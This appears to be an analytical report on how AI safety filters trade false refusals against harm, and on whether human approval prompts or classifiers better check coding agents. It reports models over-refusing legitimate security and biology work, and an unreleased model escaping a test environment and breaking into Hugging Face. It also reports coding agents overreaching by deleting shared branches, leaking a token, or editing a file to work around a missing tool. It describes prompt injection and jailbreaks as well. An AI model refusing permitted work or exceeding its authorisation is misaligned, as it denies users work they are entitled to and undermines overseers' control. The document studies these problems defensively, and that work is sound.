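Models refused requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused more often when students said they had permission, and removing such statements cut the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. This may be reasonable, because a model can't check the statement and an attacker can type it too. If attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, the claim is mild evidence of an attack.

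Campbell's results show that models can often refuse requests from people who do legitimate security work. They don't show whether the refusals were worth it, because the sample included no attackers whom a refusal might have stopped. Many of the refusals may also have come from the models' own training, so removing a separate filter might not have prevented them.

A refusal does more harm when time is short. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes an incident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which delayed their response. If a break-in costs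 a company $10,000 an hour, a two-hour delay costs $20,000, as much as 20,000 of the $1 refusals in the table.

The developer pays for the computing but, like the online shop with its extra sign-in step, bears only part of the friction. It loses money if frustrated customers leave, but not if a refusal means a security team takes two hours longer to stop an attack. It can expect blame if its model helps a terrorist, but little if its filter slows legitimate research. These incentives favour filters that are too strict. However, most of the harm from a successful attack would also fall on other people, which could lead the developer to make its filters too weak.

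### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's much broader filters for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, drew complaints within hours. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system told the user and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

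At the launch, Anthropic said that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries and the flags fell on them at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, five times the earlier rate.

Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes IBM security researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Claude Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that developers could not get it to check smart contracts, the programs that control cryptocurrency, and that one biologist said a greeting was enough to trigger the switch to a fallback model. In IlSoftware.it's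 *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz describes triggering the switch with standard cancer terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts. The fallback rate reached 100% on one programming benchmark.

These complaints show that the filters caught requests with no plausible connection to an attack, but they can't show how common the problem was, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post. Anthropic had admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal.

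*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology at first because building a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Suppose the broad filter reduced the model's total value to users by 5%, and a precise one needed eight more weeks. Releasing the model at once would lose 5% of eight weeks' value, while waiting would lose all of it. Biologists gained little from the early release, but they would have had to wait under the other plan too. This is a good argument against delay, but it doesn't rebut critics who thought a narrower filter would have been safe enough from the start.

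Passing flagged requests to an older model also meant that each false positive did less harm, because the user still got help from that model. This justifies flagging requests on weaker evidence. In its later account of the security filter, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks anyway, and said it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It listed debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it among the uses it did not intend to block.

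Unlike the other launch filters, the one that limited help with developing advanced AI models worsened the answers without telling the user. Bai gives Anthropic's estimate that it affected 0.03% of traffic. The company reversed this decision within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that visible filters have to withstand people who probe them, while an invisible one could be narrower and raise very few false positives, but that choosing an invisible one was "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false positive can do far more harm than a visible one, because the user may rely on the bad answer instead of looking for help elsewhere, so a low false positive rate doesn't always mean little harm.

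On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. If the classifier helped to end the suspension, it was worth a lot to honest users, who had lost access for nearly three weeks. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of protection against new ones.

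In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for the biology filter and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often, and Anthropic said it still generally caught the dangerous requests. If so, most of the earlier blocks had added little safety. The filter continued to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

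### What a filter adds to the model behind it

A model with no filter already refuses many dangerous requests, so a filter should get credit only for stopping harmful answers that the model would otherwise have given. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the filter's refusals from those of the model behind it. In one comparison, they put two filters in front of the same model and sent each system 100 harmful requests. The first filter blocked 99 requests and the second blocked none, yet the two systems refused 100 and 91 requests in total, because the model itself refused 91 of the requests that the second filter let through.

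The model refused 91 requests without any help from the second guardrail, so the first guardrail probably added only about nine refusals, even though it made 99. Using 99 in a cost-benefit test would overstate the first guardrail's benefit, just as a count of blocked emails overstates what a spam filter adds.

In three other settings, a single guardrail accounted for 0%, 41% to 45%, and 99% of the refusals, depending on how much of the request it could read. The 99% figure came from a test that gave the guardrail information no filter in real use would have. A buyer who sees only the combined refusal rate can't tell these cases apart.

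*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They included a refusal-priming prompt, which is a standing instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and a guard model, which is a classifier that checks requests and answers.

| Safeguard | Strongest attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
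|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

The priming prompt did nothing against the strongest attack, and it made the model refuse nearly five times as many harmless requests. It did cut the success rate of a simpler attack from 32% to 13%, but the guard model cut that rate to zero, so for a developer who already uses the guard model, the prompt probably adds little except friction. Using all seven safeguards instead of the guard model alone reduced successful attacks by about one percentage point, which could be chance, and raised false refusals by 57 points.

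The harmless requests in this test were designed to resemble dangerous ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The guard model's result also depends on the method of attack, since a different method succeeded in 19% of attempts.

### How much worse must a harmful answer be?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, worked out how bad a harmful answer has to be, compared with a false refusal, before extra caution pays. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a change makes a system refuse an extra fraction Δ_benign of harmless requests and prevents a fraction Δ_harmful of harmful answers. If a harmful answer is *k* times as bad as a false refusal, the change pays when *k* is above

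k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δ_benign / Δ_harmful)

This is the threshold rule for false alarms, rearranged to find the cost ratio.

One study found that attaching a blank image to a request, with no filter involved, made some models more likely to refuse it. With the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive subjects rose by 51 percentage points, and its rate of harmful answers fell by 18 points. That is 2.8 points of added false refusals for each point by which harmful answers fell. The ratio was 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 6.8 for GPT-4o mini.

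Zhang and colleagues did not measure π and left it to whoever runs the model. The table shows how much the result depends on π. The last two columns apply the same formula to Anthropic's filters, using the 81-point rise in the share of jailbreaks blocked in the 2025 tests and assuming that the 2026 filter blocks as many.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Blank image | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
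|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 280 to 670 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28,000 to 68,000 | 47 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.8 million to 6.8 million | 4,700 | 620 |

The blank image is a very poor safeguard because it affects harmless requests more than harmful ones. The filters look far better, partly because of which requests were used to test each safeguard. On three of the four commercial models tested, the blank image raised refusals of plainly neutral requests by two points or less. Its row should therefore use the share of harmful requests among sensitive ones, which is surely higher than the share in all traffic. The 81 points come from artificial jailbreak attempts, and real attackers may do better or worse.

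If one request in a million is harmful and a false refusal costs $1, the 2026 filter is worth using when a harmful answer does more than $620 of damage on average, or about $740 after adding the cost of computing. Most harmful answers probably cause no damage, because the person was curious or gave up. If one harmful answer in 10,000 contributes to a $10 million loss, the average damage is $1,000 and the filter is worth using, but if only one in 100,000 does, the average is $100 and it is not.

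Developers can count how many requests a filter flags, but they can't get π from that count, because a student and a poisoner can type the same question. Experts could review a random sample of flagged requests and estimate how many were dangerous, but they would have to guess what the users meant to do, and they would still miss the harmful requests that the filter didn't flag.

### When attackers can use another model

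Bianco argues that filters on commercial models mostly slow down defenders. An attacker can choose an open-weight model that refuses very little, or remove the safety training from one that refuses more. If that model is as useful for the attack as the commercial one, the filter prevents nothing and still has all its drawbacks. He thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with commercial models.

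Anthropic accepts the principle behind this argument. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with available tools. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe just before then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero now because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding a flaw only if other widely available models can't find it.

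A filter can still help when attackers could use other models, because switching takes effort. An attacker has to find a suitable model, get hardware or a service to run it, and work around its weaknesses. Bianco says that most organisations lack the expertise to switch as quickly as Hugging Face did. If professional security teams find it difficult, many amateur attackers will too. Professional attackers are much harder to stop this way, as Bianco also reports that state-sponsored groups moved to models they ran themselves after losing access to commercial ones.

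The benefit therefore depends on how much harm amateurs could do. Suppose 90 amateurs and 10 professionals want to attack, and a filter stops 80% of the amateurs but none of the professionals. If each amateur would do $1,000 of damage and each professional $1 million, the filter prevents $72,000 out of about $10.1 million in damage, less than 1%. If the unfiltered model would let amateurs do as much damage as professionals, the filter prevents $72 million out of $100 million. Ordinary computer crime may be closer to the first case. Sharma and colleagues worried about the second, in which a model gives people without training the abilities of an expert.

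The filter's benefit also shrinks over time. If open-weight models gain the same ability six months later, the filter delays the attacks by about six months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, but less so if the filter also stops defenders from using the model.

### Verified access

A developer can reduce that conflict by checking who the user is instead of guessing intent from the wording of a request. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its security filters lifted, to a small group of defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. It also opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive filters for biology. It intends to block riskier security work on Fable 5, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

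Checking users' identities changes the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful among the public but only one in a million among verified users. If each false refusal costs $1, the 2026 filter breaks even when a harmful answer does an average of $6 of damage for the public and $620 for verified users. If the average damage is $100, the filter is worth having for the public, but the developer should remove it for verified users. A checked identity also provides information that a typed claim of permission doesn't, which is why Campbell recommended building authorisation into the system instead of leaving it to the prompt.

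Verification also takes money and time. If checking one person costs $200, and each false refusal wastes $5 of that person's working time, verification saves money in the first year only for someone who would otherwise meet more than 40 false refusals. It therefore suits a full-time security analyst better than a student or hobbyist, and the students in Campbell's study might not qualify. The process is also too slow to start during a break-in, so a security team has to enrol beforehand or, as Bianco advises, keep another model ready.

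Giving verified users a model with fewer restrictions also creates a new risk, because a criminal who steals a verified account gets the same access. These accounts therefore need stronger protection than ordinary ones. Developers may also be unable to check whether a user qualifies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that export controls required the company to exclude foreign nationals, and that it shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

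### Why developers use capability thresholds

Since developers don't know the base rate or the harm per answer, many decide when to add filters by testing what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks published by twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company must have certain safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should pause if it can't provide them.

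A threshold is a rough version of the marginal test. If a model can't tell people more about weapons than a search engine can, a filter prevents almost no harm, so its false refusals aren't justified. Once the model can tell them more, the filter's possible benefit rises sharply. Companies set thresholds in advance because dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, some harms would be irreversible, and a company about to release a product has a strong reason to decide that the risk is acceptable.

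A company can't decide how strict a filter should be from a capability threshold alone. It also has to say how much risk it will accept and how many false refusals it will impose to reach that level. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone could measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

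Several companies judge their risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. This makes sense for one company because a filter prevents little when the same help is available elsewhere. But suppose ten companies have models that could assist the same attack. Once one drops its filter, each of the others can truthfully say that dropping its own adds little risk, and soon none of them has a filter. Stelling and colleagues warned that comparisons with rivals could weaken standards across the industry in this way. A threshold that depends only on what the model can do prevents this, but it can leave a careful company with the burden of a filter that attackers avoid by using a competitor's model.

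## Is it worth asking a person to approve an AI agent's actions?

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a programmer's computer as well as answer questions. When a user reports a bug, the agent reads the project's files, edits the code, runs commands to test the result and repeats these steps until the tests pass. One bad command can delete a folder, publish a password or damage a live database. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve the next action before it runs. Each prompt takes a few seconds of attention, and it prevents harm only if the person reads it and rejects harmful actions.

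### Why agents ask

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons the company's coding agent, Claude Code, might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user authorised, for example by using a password it found while looking for something else. It may misjudge how much a command will affect and delete a shared resource that it mistook for a test copy. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). The model may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

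The first kind has already caused trouble inside Anthropic. Claude Code deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Risk that remains | Friction | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Dangerous actions the person approves | A stop at almost every command | Little |
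| Sandbox | Damage inside the boundary, and anything a person lets out | Stops only at the boundary | High, since each new tool needs configuring |
| Classifier decides | Dangerous actions it misses | An occasional wrong block | Low for the user |
| No checks | Every dangerous action the agent attempts | None | None |

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which folders a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker without the network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access without the folder limit. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. But someone has to maintain these limits, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points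 out that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

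A sandbox and a classifier also work together. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) described a typical sample of 10,000 actions that OpenAI's agent, Codex, took inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. However, OpenAI says that the reviewing model does not check routine actions the sandbox already allows, so it would not stop a command that ruined the project's own files.

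Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August and suggests that many users were approving by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

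In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". Approval prompts and password rules use up the same limited willingness to comply, and these users had apparently run out of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign that users want the system to decide for them, since users may be approving out of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

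Some approval prompts give people too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine no matter what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The prompt was uninformative in 31 of them, and the user had turned on automatic approval in 80.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem almost as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely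 than other developers to approve without close review (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but few people have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

### The planted commands

Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, who used Claude Code in a special test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones.

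Anthropic's counts also show how much the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 88% of the commands that people approved. People caught only 5% of those the classifier allowed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

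Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### What it costs to catch one command

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command, each prompt takes five seconds, and an hour of the programmer's time is worth $60. The first three rows below use the catch rates from Anthropic's study. The last describes an imaginary reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each prompt and catches 90% of dangerous commands.

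| Reviewer | Prompts per command caught | Attention | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester (13.6%) | 7,353 | 10.2 hours | $613 |
| Early in a session (17%) | 5,882 | 8.2 hours | $490 |
| After 50 prompts (5%) | 20,000 | 27.8 hours | $1,667 |
| Careful reviewer (90%) | 1,111 | 9.3 hours | $556 |

Compared with no checks at all, ordinary manual approval is worth its cost if a dangerous command does more than $613 of damage on average. Restoring a deleted database could easily cost more than that. The careful reviewer spends about as much time per dangerous command caught as the average tester and lets far fewer through. Careful review is hard to sustain, though, because 1,000 prompts would take more than eight hours.

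Having a person approve 1,000 prompts costs $83. If a classifier is already in place, this approval raises the chance of catching the one dangerous command among them by 0.57 percentage points, at the rates in the study. It is worth the cost only if that command would do at least about $14,600 of damage. Some commands could do that much, especially on production systems.

These figures depend heavily on how common dangerous prompts are assumed to be. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the average tester needs 102 hours to catch one. At the rate assumed earlier, if a sandbox removes 84% of prompts but every dangerous command still needs approval to leave it, the time falls to 1.6 hours, even if people pay no more attention than before.

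### The classifier's own mistakes

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

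The classifier screens actions in two stages. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, adding the second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more overreaching action. The second stage is worth having if a missed overreaching action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a wrong block.

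After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to retry. If a retry costs ten cents, 780 of them cost $78, which suggests that the first stage alone would be better wherever a dangerous command does more than $78 of damage. But wrongly blocking 8.5% of commands would bring a session to the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 commands, and the user would then have to approve commands by hand again.

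### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or commissioned all of its tests. The planted-command study also differs from ordinary work in ways that could favour the classifier. The testers weren't protecting their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The commands were clearly dangerous, while much real overreach is dangerous only because of what the user did or didn't ask for. Still, only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

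Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence because they come from sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, which are not a random sample. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose the system had flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, and ten in each group were seriously harmful. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes had the same number of them.

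The classifier's effect on prompt injection is also hard to measure. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with checks switched off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. The reviewing model in Codex had more attacks left to stop, and it cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

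OpenAI's own tests had similar results to Anthropic's. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the out-of-sandbox actions in a sample of internal use and denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach. Testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to offer guarantees.

Independent tests are less favourable to classifiers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Some unsafe actions got through because auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project. For example, when the usual program for deleting stored items was missing, the agent edited the file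 that listed them instead. Even excluding those edits, the classifier missed 70% of unsafe actions.

Ji and colleagues said their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as possible. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, which lacked some later improvements. Their results show that it can fail badly when instructions are vague. They did not ask people to judge the same actions, so the results don't show that a person clicking through prompts would do better.

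One independent study suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked to approve or refuse each action refused 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

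Several differences could explain the higher figure. There were only 18 prompts, they were in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. On the other hand, much of the overreach was mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have wanted it. Participants took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, Anthropic's average tester would need about 16 hours, rather than ten, to catch one command.

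Yan also found that rules set in advance didn't help. Participants in another group set each kind of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action by hand.

### Calculations that assume people catch errors

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the size of the loss. One example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. The paper assumes that with a kill switch and mandatory human approval of unusual orders, only 15% of failures would lead to harm, which would cut the expected loss to about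 $74 million.

They offer no data on how often people catch such errors. If approval were the only protection and people caught 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, the expected loss would be about $423 million. That is probably too pessimistic, because people use a kill switch after losses have become visible, and unusual orders may attract more attention than routine prompts. But estimating the value of human approval requires a measured catch rate, as it does for a detector.

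### Fewer and larger decisions

If reviewers become less attentive as prompts accumulate, asking for approval less often could prevent more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 50 prompts, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. When the system requested approval for all 125 test actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it requested approval for only the 72% of actions it rated riskiest.

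Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they tired. Asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts include most of the dangerous commands. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, and the person catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If asked about every command, the person catches 8% of the dangerous ones. If asked about only 50 commands chosen at random, the person catches about 4%, but if those 50 include 90% of the dangerous commands, the person catches about 15%.

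Another approach is to ask people to approve plans instead of single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People evidently read plans more critically, but many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

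Reviewing plans may still prevent some overreach, because a plan to delete every old branch shows the reviewer the scope of the deletion before it starts. A two-minute review also takes less time than answering 100 five-second prompts, which takes more than eight minutes. But approving a good plan doesn't protect against a malicious web page that redirects the agent halfway through, so the individual steps still need a sandbox or a classifier.

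Approvers could also see what a command does before deciding. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, lists the resulting changes and uses a second model to check whether they fit the user's request. If the check fails, the system restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly damaged a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with their system and 62.7% with auto mode, although they had replaced auto mode's usual classifier model. Their system wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks, compared with 62% when it ran without the list of changes. They didn't test whether such a list would help human approvers. Restoring files also can't recall data that has already left the computer.

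Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a tool that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. An agent without the production password can't leak it, even if a person or auto mode approves a harmful command.

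For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that firms relying on such review check whether their reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. If a team refused only 7 of 50 planted commands, its true catch rate would probably be between about 7% and 26%, which is precise enough to show that its approvals provide little protection.
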